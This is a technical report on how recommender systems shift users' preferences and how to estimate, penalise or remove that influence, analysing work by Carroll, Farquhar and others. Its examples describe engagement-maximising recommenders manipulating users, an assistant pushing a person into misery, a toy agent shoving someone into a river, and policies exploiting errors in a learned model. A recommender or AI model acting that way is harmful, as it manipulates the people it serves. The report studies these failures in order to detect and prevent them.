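Nearly all of the logged trajectories contribute almost nothing to the estimate. About 35 per cent of them show the favourite all ten times, and each of these gets a weight of about 0.00000005. A trajectory that never shows the favourite gets a weight of 1.6 billion, but occurs once in ten billion trajectories.

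Randomising some of the slates helps, but it matters a great deal how the site distributes them.

| What the site logs | Logged trajectories per random one, ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite 90%, each other slate 2% | 270 million | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| The same policy, with half of all slates randomised | 75 | 420,000 |
| The same policy, with 1% of users on fully random feeds | at most 100 | at most 100 |
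| The same policy, with half of users on fully random feeds | at most 2 | at most 2 |

In the second row, every user gets an equal mixture of ordinary and random slates, which raises the probability of each non-favourite slate from 2 to 9.3 per cent. The mean squared weight falls to 1.54 per step but still compounds with each step. If the ordinary slates were replaced by ones that always showed the favourite, the mean squared weight over ten steps would be about 220. In the last two rows, some users see only random slates. When half of users do, any trajectory is at least half as likely in the logs as under the random policy, so no weight can exceed 2, however long the trajectory.

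A site that wants to learn about long-term effects should therefore keep a small group of users on random feeds from their first visit, instead of scattering random slates across everyone's feeds. Over ten steps, the 1 per cent group provides nearly as much information as randomising half of all slates, and over thirty steps it provides thousands of times more. It also requires far fewer random slates.

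The usual measure of uncertainty may not reveal that the weights have failed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance of the weights rises from 14.4 at eight steps to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes is smaller at 64 steps than at 32, because the trajectories with the largest weights are too rare to appear in the sample. An analyst could mistake this for a precise result. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), by contrast, the values often grew so large that the computer recorded them as infinite.

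This problem is different from identifiability, for which any nonzero chance of showing each slate is enough if logs are unlimited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that such results leave out the exponential amount of data required.

Weighting also requires the logged policy's probabilities, which the analyst has to estimate if the site didn't record them. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) finds that estimating them from users' histories reduces the variance in large samples, even when the true probabilities are known. But this estimation also adds a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps and can be serious in small samples.

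### Combining both routes

*Doubly robust* estimators use a user model for a first estimate and importance weights to correct it. For a single step, with $y_i$ for user $i$'s outcome and $\hat m(s_i)$ for the model's prediction after slate $s_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat m(\pi_0)+w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat m(s_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat m(\pi_0)$ is the average prediction over slates from the neutral policy. If the model is right, the correction averages to zero. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias. With enough data, the estimate is therefore right if either part is. Versions for many steps apply the same idea repeatedly, and *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) extends it to treatments with more than two options, as slates would be.

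This makes doubly robust estimators attractive to a site that records its slate probabilities, because the weights are then exact. But the variance of these estimators still grows. If the user model explained 90 per cent of the variation in the outcome, the 270 million trajectories in the example would fall to about 27 million.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that avoiding exponential growth in the variance takes further assumptions. The most common is that the analyst observes the whole state on which future behaviour depends. The analyst can then reweight each state by how much more often the random policy would lead to it, instead of weighting entire trajectories, and the variance no longer has to grow exponentially. Marta's preferences and expectations aren't observed, so this method isn't available unless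 the site finds a good way to measure them.

*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how late deliveries affect customers of Uber's food-delivery service, whose beliefs and preferences the company can't observe. It handles these hidden states by estimating only how long-run outcomes would change if delays became very slightly more common. For each order, the method uses one weight, based on the probability of a delay, and adds up the customer's outcomes over a fixed number of later periods. It avoids the exponential growth because it never multiplies weights across orders, but it requires the effects of past delays to fade.

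An analyst could use the same approach to estimate the effect of raising the share of random slates from, say, 10 to 11 per cent. The natural trajectory requires a share of 100 per cent, so the analyst would have to assume that each further one-point increase has the same effect. This assumption holds in the sport example, where the user's taste changes in proportion to sport's share of the feed, but not under biased assimilation. The method would also miss permanent changes in taste, since it relies on every effect eventually fading.

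## Measuring and penalising departures from the baseline

Rollouts estimate how Marta's preferences would have developed under the neutral policy. A site that wants to compare recommenders, or train one to leave her preferences alone, must also turn the gap between this natural preference trajectory and her actual one into a number. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, base theirs on the items she chooses. Write $x_t^{\pi}$ for the item she picks at step $t$ under the deployed policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ for her preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\pi_0}$ for the preferences she would have had by then under the neutral policy. Their distance is

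$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi_0}\Big].$$

For each item Marta chose, $D$ adds its value under her actual preferences minus its value under her natural ones. If she picks a political interview in December, when her interest in politics is 0.6 instead of its natural 0.5, that step adds 0.1 to $D$. A large total means the site has led her to enjoy things she would otherwise have cared little for.

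### When the distance is zero or negative

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, items and preferences are directions on a circle. If we treat them as unit vectors, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the preference. Three single-step cases show how $D$ behaves.

| Chosen item | Induced preference | Natural preference | Value under induced preference | Value under natural preference | $D$ |
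|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 270° | 80° | 1 | −0.98 | 1.98 |
| 0° | 30° | −30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0° | 60° | 0° | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The measure is meant to catch cases like the top row. The simulation has two points that attract users, at 80° and 270°. A user who would have gone to one but ends up at the other now loves items they would have strongly disliked. In the middle row, the two preferences are 60° apart, but the chosen item lies halfway between them, so $D$ is zero. In the bottom row, the preferences are also 60° apart, but $D$ is negative because the site has made the user less fond of what they are watching.

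In mathematics, a metric is never negative and is zero only when the two things compared are identical. $D$ fails both conditions. In practice, its negative steps can cancel positive ones, so ten steps at 0.5 followed by ten at −0.5 add up to zero. Values from different users can cancel in the same way.

Cancellation can happen even within one slate. Suppose Marta's December preferences for cooking and politics are (0.5, 0.6) and would have been (0.6, 0.5) under the neutral policy. A political interview contributes 0.1 and a recipe contributes −0.1. With $\beta=2$ she picks the interview 55 per cent of the time, so the expected contribution is only 0.01, although the two preference vectors are 0.14 apart.

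The sign of $D$ can also depend on the overall level of her preferences, which her choices don't reveal. Preferences of (0.1, 0.2) would produce the same choices as (0.5, 0.6), as long as she always has to pick something, but they would change the interview's contribution from 0.1 to −0.3. The simulation avoids this problem because a direction on a circle has no overall level. An analyst with real logs would have to settle the level and scale of preferences before interpreting a particular value of $D$.

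### Comparing preferences directly

Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. One alternative is to ignore the chosen items and compare only the preferences under the two policies, for example by the distance between their averages, as Kanwal and Tran do. This distance is positive in all three circle examples. It misses the change in the earlier example, where a site moves half its users from 0.5 to 0.9 and half to 0.1, because the average stays at 0.5.

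A distance between whole distributions detects the split. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which we would have to move users' preferences to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 0.4. Unlike $D$, it treats all changes in preference alike, whether or not they affect how the user values what they watch. It is therefore more complete than $D$ but less informative about what the change means for the user.

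Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, compare rankings. They calculate how likely a simulated user would be to click each item if it were shown alone, and list the favourites in order. If $L_0$ is the list before any recommendations and $L_r$ the list after round $r$, their measure of preference shift is

$$1-(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|L_{0,:d}\cap L_{r,:d}|}{d}.$$

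The fraction is the share of the top $d$ items that the two lists have in common, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. The result runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. With $p=0.9$, swapping the top two items in a long list gives a shift of 0.1, while swapping the second and third gives 0.045.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale and level, because doubling every value or adding the same amount to each leaves the order unchanged. But they lose information about strength. If Marta's favourite topic falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while the next stays at 0.5, the measured shift is zero. More seriously for this report's purposes, Zhu and colleagues compare users with their own starting point, so natural change counts as shift. An analyst could fix this by replacing $L_0$ with the list the user would have had at round $r$ under the neutral policy.

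Zhu and colleagues also define a *manipulation score* for a single slate. It rises when a ranking gets more clicks than one ordered by the user's initial preferences, and when a smaller share of the clicks goes to items the user initially favoured. The lowest possible score, 1, means that neither happened. In a test with users simulated from search logs, ordering results to maximise clicks raised the click rate from 0.196 to 0.232 and cut the share of clicks on initial favourites from 84 to 55 per cent, giving a score of 1.38. Each user saw one slate at a time, with no carry-over between rounds, so the score reflects how the order of items affects choices and can't show that anyone's preferences changed.

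### One user under two policies

$D$ has another disadvantage. The term $(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi_0}$ multiplies a user's choice under the deployed policy by the same user's preferences under the neutral one, and nobody can observe both because each user experiences only one of the two policies.

A randomised experiment doesn't solve the problem, even with unlimited users and a perfect survey of preferences. Suppose that half the users in the deployed group care only about politics and always pick interviews, while the other half care only about cooking and always pick recipes. Each values what they pick at 1. The neutral group has the same split between politics and cooking. These results would be the same whether the site changed no one's interests or switched every user from one interest to the other.

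| What would have happened to the deployed group under the neutral policy | Value of their choices under natural preferences | $D$ per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every user would have had the same preference anyway | 1 | 0 |
| Users' natural preferences are unrelated to their actual ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every user would have had the opposite preference | 0 | 1 |

The site has influenced nobody in the top row and reversed everybody's tastes in the bottom one, yet the experiment would produce the same data. In general,

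$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi_0}\big]=\mathbb{E}[x_t^{\pi}]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[u_t^{\pi_0}]+\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_{t,k}^{\pi},\,u_{t,k}^{\pi_0}\big),$$

where $k$ runs over topics. The two groups supply the averages but not the covariances, which describe whether the people who pick politics on the real site are the ones who would have liked it anyway.

Knowing where users started can help. If every newcomer cared about only one topic, and nobody in the neutral group ever changed, each user's starting preference would reveal their natural one. If everybody started out equally keen on both topics, it would reveal nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no true counterfactuals. To estimate the natural path they use Algorithm 2, which in effect assumes that once we know a user's starting preferences, the user's later history tells us nothing more about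 that path:

$$\mathbb{P}(x_t^{\pi},u_t^{\pi_0}\mid u_0)=\mathbb{P}(x_t^{\pi}\mid u_0)\,\mathbb{P}(u_t^{\pi_0}\mid u_0).$$

Events such as Marta's sister's new job break this assumption, because they push a user's preferences the same way under either policy. If everyone starts out the same and such events account for all later differences, the top row of the table is correct. The assumption instead gives the value in the middle row, so the site would get a $D$ of 0.5 per step without having influenced anybody.

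The size of the error also varies between recommenders. A recommender that keeps up with changes in its users' lives produces choices that closely match their natural preferences, and the assumption leaves out this match. One that leads everybody to pick the same item has no such covariance, so its $D$ is free of this error. Comparing the two by $D$ could therefore make the more responsive one look worse than it is.

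An analyst can estimate the average induced shift without the assumption, since $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_t]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u_t]$ each come from one group, and can also estimate the Wasserstein distance between the groups without it. But both measures are zero in every row of the table, so the analyst can't use them to tell whether the site has swapped its users' tastes. To study individuals, the analyst has to assume something about how the two paths are related, and should probably report how much $D$ varies under other plausible assumptions.

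### Turning the distance into a training penalty

A site can calculate $D$ for a finished recommender or train a new one to keep $D$ small. For training, Carroll and colleagues use two versions of the distance, one from the user's natural preferences and one from the user's initial preferences $u_0$. They acknowledge that neither captures everything of value, and describe combining them with engagement as a way to hedge.

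Write $V_{\text{now}}$ for the total expected value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, $V_{\text{start}}$ for their value under the initial preferences, and $V_{\text{nat}}$ for their value under the natural ones. The distances are then $V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{start}}$ and $V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{nat}}$. Subtracting $\nu_1$ times the distance from the start and $\nu_2$ times the distance from the natural path gives

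$$V_{\text{now}}-\nu_1(V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{start}})-\nu_2(V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{nat}})=(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)V_{\text{now}}+\nu_1V_{\text{start}}+\nu_2V_{\text{nat}}.$$

As long as $\nu_1+\nu_2$ is less than 1, dividing by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$ doesn't change which policy scores best. The objective becomes

$$V_{\text{now}}+\nu_1'V_{\text{start}}+\nu_2'V_{\text{nat}},\qquad \nu_i'=\frac{\nu_i}{1-\nu_1-\nu_2}.$$

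Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally in their experiments, so $\nu_1'=\nu_2'=1$, which corresponds to $\nu_1=\nu_2=1/3$. The new weights grow quickly as $\nu_1+\nu_2$ approaches 1. Setting both original weights to 0.1 gives new weights of 0.125, while setting both to 0.45 gives 4.5.

When the original weights add up to 1, the user's actual preferences drop out of the objective and the division is impossible. When they add up to more than 1, the weight on the user's actual preferences is negative. With $\nu_1=\nu_2=0.75$, the objective is $-0.5V_{\text{now}}+0.75V_{\text{start}}+0.75V_{\text{nat}}$, which rewards the recommender for making users enjoy their choices less. An engineer who raises the penalties as a precaution could cause this by accident. Tuning $\nu_1'$ and $\nu_2'$ directly, and keeping them positive, avoids the problem.

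Even the version with equal weights can favour items that a user now dislikes. Suppose a user started at 130°, would naturally have moved to 80°, and is at 270° because of the site. An item at 270° is worth 1 to them now, but adding its values under the initial and natural preferences brings its score down to −0.75. An item at 105° is worth −0.97 to them now, but the same addition brings its score up to 0.85. The penalty is meant to make a recommender less likely to move users to 270° in the first place. For a user who is already there, it would favour items they don't want because those items suit preferences they no longer have or never had.

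Training takes place entirely inside the learned user model. At each step of a simulated visit, the procedure

1. estimates the simulated user's initial and current preferences from the slates and choices so far,
2. runs the from-the-start procedure to estimate their natural preferences at that step,
3. draws a slate from the policy in training and simulates a choice, and
4. calculates the reward, including the penalty.

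Unless the neutral slate is fixed, as it is in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, estimating natural preferences can take a lot of computation because it needs its own rollouts at every step. With 1,000 rollouts per step, a ten-step visit would require about 55,000 extra simulated choices.

Algorithm 3, the paper's pseudocode for this procedure, has a sign error. It adds $D$ to engagement to calculate the reward, where $D$ is induced value minus natural value, but the objective elsewhere in the paper subtracts $D$. In the example with the item at 270° and the natural preference at 80°, adding $D$ would raise the step's reward from 1 to 2.98, so the recommender would learn to move users as far as possible from their natural paths. The error is probably only in the printed version, because the penalised reinforcement-learning policy in the paper's experiments stayed closer to the natural path.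 An implementation based on the pseudocode needs to subtract $D$ instead.

### Whether staying near the natural path is safe

The penalty rests on the premise that a recommender is unlikely to do much harm if it keeps users' preferences close to where they would have gone anyway. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined a version of this premise using small invented examples in which they knew exactly how the person would change. They compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them, including the two that rely on the natural path.

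Their *natural-shifts objective* scores what the system does by the standards of the person as they would have been without it. With $R_\theta(t)$ for the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)\Big].$$

This closely resembles the penalised objective with $\nu_1=0$ and $\nu_2=1$, which leaves only $V_{\text{nat}}$. Because the system can't change the standards it is judged by, one might expect it to have no reason to influence anyone.

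In a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is living as a poet he hates it and scores each step at −10. The natural-shifts objective evaluates his life using the preferences he would have had if left alone, which rate being a poet highly. The policy that maximises this objective therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

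$D$ has the same flaw. The value of being a poet is low under Derek's induced preferences and high under his natural ones, so $D$ is negative, as in the bottom row of the circle examples, and a penalty based on it would become a bonus. The same can happen with clickbait. In another of their examples, a person gets clickbait at every step even though it would leave them disillusioned, because the objective keeps using the standards of somebody who has never been disappointed by it.

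Carroll and colleagues' *constrained objective* rules out influence altogether. It maximises the person's scores according to their actual state at each step, but only among policies under which every path of cognitive states is exactly as likely as under inaction:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This constraint protects Derek, but it makes inaction the only optimal policy in most of their examples. A recommender could be almost as restricted. In the earlier sport example, where equal odds left the user's taste at 0.50, the constraint would require every feed to be exactly 50 per cent sport. The site could still choose which matches to show, as long as the choice didn't affect the user's taste. Allowing taste to differ from the baseline by up to 0.05 after ten steps would let the site raise sport's share to about 58 per cent, but someone would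 have to justify that limit.

Both objectives also rule out helping people change for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now and scores it at −100, but once energised she would score further nudges at 100. Under both objectives, the trainer's best action is to do nothing.

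Diana's example has exactly the same mathematical structure as the earlier one, in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. In both, from the second step onwards, the influenced person scores the system's action 200 points higher than they would have naturally. No formula that uses only these scores and the rules by which people change can therefore permit Diana's trainer and forbid Bob's recommender. Someone has to decide that it is good to come to want exercise but not conspiracy theories. That judgement can't be read off the natural path, since people also drift into gambling and conspiracy theories without a recommender's help.

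A different test from the same paper requires every reachable version of the person to consider the system at least as good as inaction. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career even though this changes what Taylor wants. The test still forbids Diana's nudge, because the tired Diana objects. It therefore permits some beneficial influence that the natural path would rule out, but only when no version of the person objects.

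Carroll and colleagues never offered the 2022 measure as a definition of harm, and that is its best defence. They call natural shifts a set of changes they somewhat trust, admit that the set is incomplete, and say that a policy that departs from it needs more investigation. They also expect the method to penalise some safe policies. If a site uses $D$ to choose which policies to investigate, a false alarm about an exercise app leads only to a review, in which the reviewers can consider whether users are glad of the change.

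This defence is much weaker for training, because a penalty steers the recommender away from beneficial influence before any reviewer can see it and overrule the false alarm. The defence also doesn't justify missing cases such as Derek's, where $D$ is negative. A site that uses $D$ as a flag would benefit from also reporting an ordinary distance between preferences and investigating large departures in either direction.

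### Removing the incentive instead

An alternative is to stop the recommender from gaining anything by changing preferences, without penalising the change itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for *delicate* parts of the world, meaning those for which it's hard to say what we want and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Its examples include political beliefs.

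Their *path-specific objective* counts only the benefits of an action that don't come about through the delicate part. Let $Z$ be the user's preferences, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The system chooses $a$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how preferences would have developed after the default. The designer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by writing down a rule for how preferences usually change, or by simply holding them fixed.

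In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point, and a short one earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent could push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, this agent takes the short route, because it starts each decision from the actual situation.

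For recommenders, this last feature makes a path-specific objective differ from $D$. If Marta has become keen on politics for any reason, including the site's earlier influence, a path-specific objective that starts from her current preferences lets the site serve those preferences. $D$ is measured from her first visit, so it would keep counting the same shift at every later step.

$D$ and the path-specific objective also differ in whose choices they count. $D$ revalues the items that the influenced user picks. The path-specific objective replaces the preferences everywhere, so it scores the clicks that a user with natural preferences would have made. The system then gains nothing from clicks that it gets by changing what people like. Under the penalised objective, it keeps some of that gain because $V_{\text{now}}$ is still part of the score.

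Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where an outer procedure scores recommenders to choose which to copy. They changed the scoring to use users' initial preferences, or an estimate of their natural ones, instead of their actual preferences. Preferences drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Simulating a random policy to estimate the natural preferences worked slightly better than the two simpler methods.

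Preferences still drifted, though. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random policy changed their preferences, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed users the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, and the delicate part is not stable in their own simulation. Similarly, an assistant with a path-specific objective could still push Derek into poetry because the ambitious Derek values the poet's life itself, and the change in his preferences would be a side effect.

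The approach also faces the problem of the unobservable pair, because it combines what would happen after one action with the preferences that would follow another. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify such effects without further assumptions. A designer can make those assumptions true in a simulator but not for real users. A recommender with no incentive to change preferences may still change them a good deal, so its operator would need to measure the induced shift anyway.

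## Simulated tests and the effects of a wrong model

An operator can't use a real site's logs to check whether a measured induced shift is accurate, because the logs don't contain users' true preferences. They also don't record how users would respond to a new recommender, whose later slates would depend on choices that nobody made. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. They trained the user model only on slates and choices, as an analyst at a real site would have to, and used the true preferences only to check the results.

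### The simulated users

Each simulated user's preference is one of 36 directions on a circle, and so is each type of content. A slate is a set of proportions, one for each type. The user picks a type with probability proportional to its share of the slate times $e^{\beta x^\top u}$. This is the logit rule adapted to proportions. The neutral slate contains all 36 types in equal shares.

Users start with preferences clustered around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. How consistently they choose, $\beta$, depends on their position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Offered the neutral slate, a user at 80° would pick items worth 0.45 on average, while a user at 270° would pick items worth 0.86 because they choose more consistently. A recommender that maximises engagement therefore gains by moving people to 270°, even though 80° is much closer to where they started.

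The rule for preference change adapts an economic theory published by Bernheim and colleagues in 2021, in which people partly choose what to like. At each step, the user considers every direction as a possible next preference. The user scores each candidate by the value they expect from future choices, judged 90 per cent by current preferences and 10 per cent by the candidate. The user then draws the next preference using another logit rule, which makes higher-scoring candidates more likely.

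Those expectations come from the recommender's latest slate but can be more one-sided than the slate itself. The simulation cubes each type's share and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a slate with 60 per cent of one type and 40 per cent of another creates an expectation of 77 and 23 per cent.

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and kept back 2,500 of them to check the user model's predictions.

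### Results under the true dynamics

Poor results could come from a flawed measure of preference shift or from a flawed user model. To separate these causes, Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored recommenders using the true dynamics. Some optimised only the next step and others the long-term total, with or without the penalties for departing from initial and natural preferences. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated visits. The last column gives the distance $D$ from the natural path, which is engagement minus the natural-preference score.

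| Training | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users came to choose items that they would, on balance, have disliked under their natural preferences. The penalty removed more than 90 per cent of this departure from natural preferences, but it also reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as slightly lower engagement, though a company might not consider the reduction slight.

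Training that optimised only the next step moved users in the same direction as unpenalised long-horizon training, but less far. Adding the penalty to next-step training improved every score, including engagement. This probably doesn't hold in general, since Carroll and colleagues say that greedily optimising the penalised objective leads to somewhat arbitrary behaviour.

### Results with the learned model

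A real site would have to estimate these scores with its user model and might also have to train the recommender inside that model. Carroll and colleagues tested both for the long-horizon recommenders.

| Long-horizon recommender | True natural-preference score | Estimated score | True $D$ | Estimated $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the true users | −1.09 | 2.05 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
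| Penalised, trained on the true users | 4.57 | 3.88 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the learned model | −1.83 | 1.48 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised, trained in the learned model | 4.43 | 4.41 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

In both pairs, the model correctly ranks the penalised recommender higher. But for the pair trained on the true users, it estimates the gap between their natural-preference scores at 1.83, when the true gap is 5.66. Most of the error is in the score of the unpenalised recommender, the one that should be flagged. The model overestimates that score by 3.14 and underestimates the penalised recommender's by 0.69. It also estimates the unpenalised recommender's $D$ at less than half its true value, and a site that investigated every policy with an estimated $D$ above 4 would not have investigated it.

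A likely reason is that this recommender keeps pushing users towards 270°, which produces histories unlike any in the logs used to train the model. In half of the logged histories, the slate at each step was chosen at random from 72, each concentrated around one of the 36 directions. Among the roughly 3,750 training histories of this kind, the expected number with all ten slates centred within 30° of 270° is about 0.0003.

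The estimates preserve the relative ordering of the policies within each pair but not across all four, although Carroll and colleagues say that they preserve it. When the three scores are added up, the penalised recommender trained on the true users has a higher actual total than the one trained in the learned model, 16.05 against 15.52. In the learned model's estimates, the one trained in that model has the higher total, 15.15 against 14.87. This kind of bias is to be expected, because a recommender trained in a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and estimates from the same model will then be too high.

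The penalised recommender trained in the learned model did well with the true users. Its natural-preference score was 4.43, almost as high as the 4.57 achieved by training on those users directly. So in this simulation, a model that badly underestimated the harm of one policy was still good enough to train another policy that avoided that harm.

### How hard the test was

The natural trajectory was unusually easy to learn from these logs. Half of the histories came from a policy that mostly showed the neutral slate, and about 5 per cent of all histories, including roughly 400 used for training, contained only that slate. Carroll and colleagues found that their model's population-level estimate of natural change looked similar to the truth. This is a useful check, but the training data already included hundreds of users in exactly the situation the model had to predict.

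The slates also varied independently of users' tastes, because neither of the two logging policies Carroll and colleagues describe uses information about the user, although they call half of the data goal-directed. The logs therefore resemble those of a randomised experiment, the best case for separating natural change from the effects of slates. Logs from a personalised recommender would have been a harder test, even with the same simulated users.

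Because all users started in the same part of the circle, an estimate close to the average natural path would have been roughly right for most of them. This may not hold on a site whose users start with very different interests, such as cooking and political activism.

The simulation covers only one way preferences might change. Curmei and colleagues review psychological effects under which the same feed could make a user like an item more, like it less or return to a personal baseline. The size of a single effect also depends on presentation. In the product-image experiment they cite, each exposure raised ratings by 0.2 points, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. A model trained on one page design could therefore be wrong about another.

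Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they note that not every real setting will have this property. Manipulation may therefore be less likely in practice than in their simulation. The results show that the method can detect and reduce manipulation when it occurs, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real systems.

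### When the assumed choice model is wrong

A model is *misspecified* when the form it assumes doesn't match the process that produced the data. Carroll and colleagues tested one kind of misspecification by giving their network the wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle while keeping the logit rule. With a moderate error, the network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics, but larger errors made its predictions worse. The loss on held-out choices, which a real site can observe, also rose with the size of the error. This supports their suggestion to use this loss to compare candidate choice models.

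The loss can reveal a wrong $\beta$ in this simulation when slates vary, because preferences are directions on a circle and have no length that could compensate for the error. Suppose a user's preference is at 0° and $\beta$ is 1. Choosing between items at 0° and 180°, the user picks the first 88 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes that $\beta$ is 4 can match this figure only by placing the preference about 76° to either side of 0°. If the analyst considers both sides equally likely, the model predicts that the user will choose an item at 0° over one at 90° about 52 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 73 per cent.

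If preferences can have any length, the same check fails. Suppose that Marta's preferences for cooking and politics stay at (0.8, 0.2) all year, but a clearer page layout doubles her consistency from $\beta=2$ to $\beta=4$. Offered a recipe and a political interview, she picks the recipe 77 per cent of the time in January and 92 per cent in December. A model that fixes $\beta$ at 2 can fit this change only by doubling its estimate of her preferences to (1.6, 0.4). It then predicts the correct choice probabilities for every slate, so no amount of choice data would show that her tastes never changed.

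The error in the estimated induced shift depends on whether her consistency would also have changed under the neutral policy. If only the personalised feed has the clearer layout, the estimate is (0.8, 0.2) when the true shift is zero. If both feeds have it, the estimate is correct when the true shift is zero, but is otherwise double the true shift.

### Small slates and whole catalogues

Even when choice prediction does reveal a wrong rule, the difference can be very small. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares the logit rule with the *exponomial* rule, under which weak options lose more of their share when a competitor appears. Suppose a user values three items at 3, 1 and 2. Offered only the first two, the user picks the second with probability 11.9 per cent under either rule. Adding the third item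 reduces that probability to 9.0 per cent under the logit rule and 5.3 per cent under the exponomial rule.

The simulation had 500 users, who each made up to 500 choices from random slates of four items. When the users followed the logit rule, a model that wrongly assumed the exponomial rule predicted their choices almost as well as the correct model, with a loss of 1.188 against 1.184. But the wrong model was much worse at predicting how users would choose from the whole set of test items at once. Its error was 7.95, against 0.03 for the correct model, measured by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

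Falling prediction loss is therefore a less reassuring sign than Carroll and colleagues' test suggests. Both models ranked items equally well, so either might have been adequate for finding the order of Marta's favourites. But $D$ also requires the strength of her preferences, and an analyst could not rely on the wrong model for that.

A wrong choice rule can also create an apparent difference between two policies. In a second experiment, Krause and Oosterhuis showed 25 items alongside either popular or unpopular competitors. When users followed the exponomial rule, an analyst who assumed the logit rule would have ranked those items an average of 6.4 places differently in the two cases, although users' preferences were identical. Two feeds usually surround the same video with different alternatives, so this error could look like an induced shift in preferences.

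They propose learning the choice rule together with the preferences, by fitting a flexible curve to the random part of users' choices. This reduced the difference to 1.6 places in the second experiment. They tested the method only on simulated data in which preferences never changed. The method also fixes the scale of preferences by convention, so it would probably not detect that Marta's choices had become more consistent.

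Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what an agent wants from its behaviour, have reached different conclusions about how serious such errors are. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about people's behaviour, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild mismatch between the model and actual behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. The results are compatible because the bound applies only when its assumptions hold. The bound is also of limited use to a site that doesn't know how wrong its behavioural model is.

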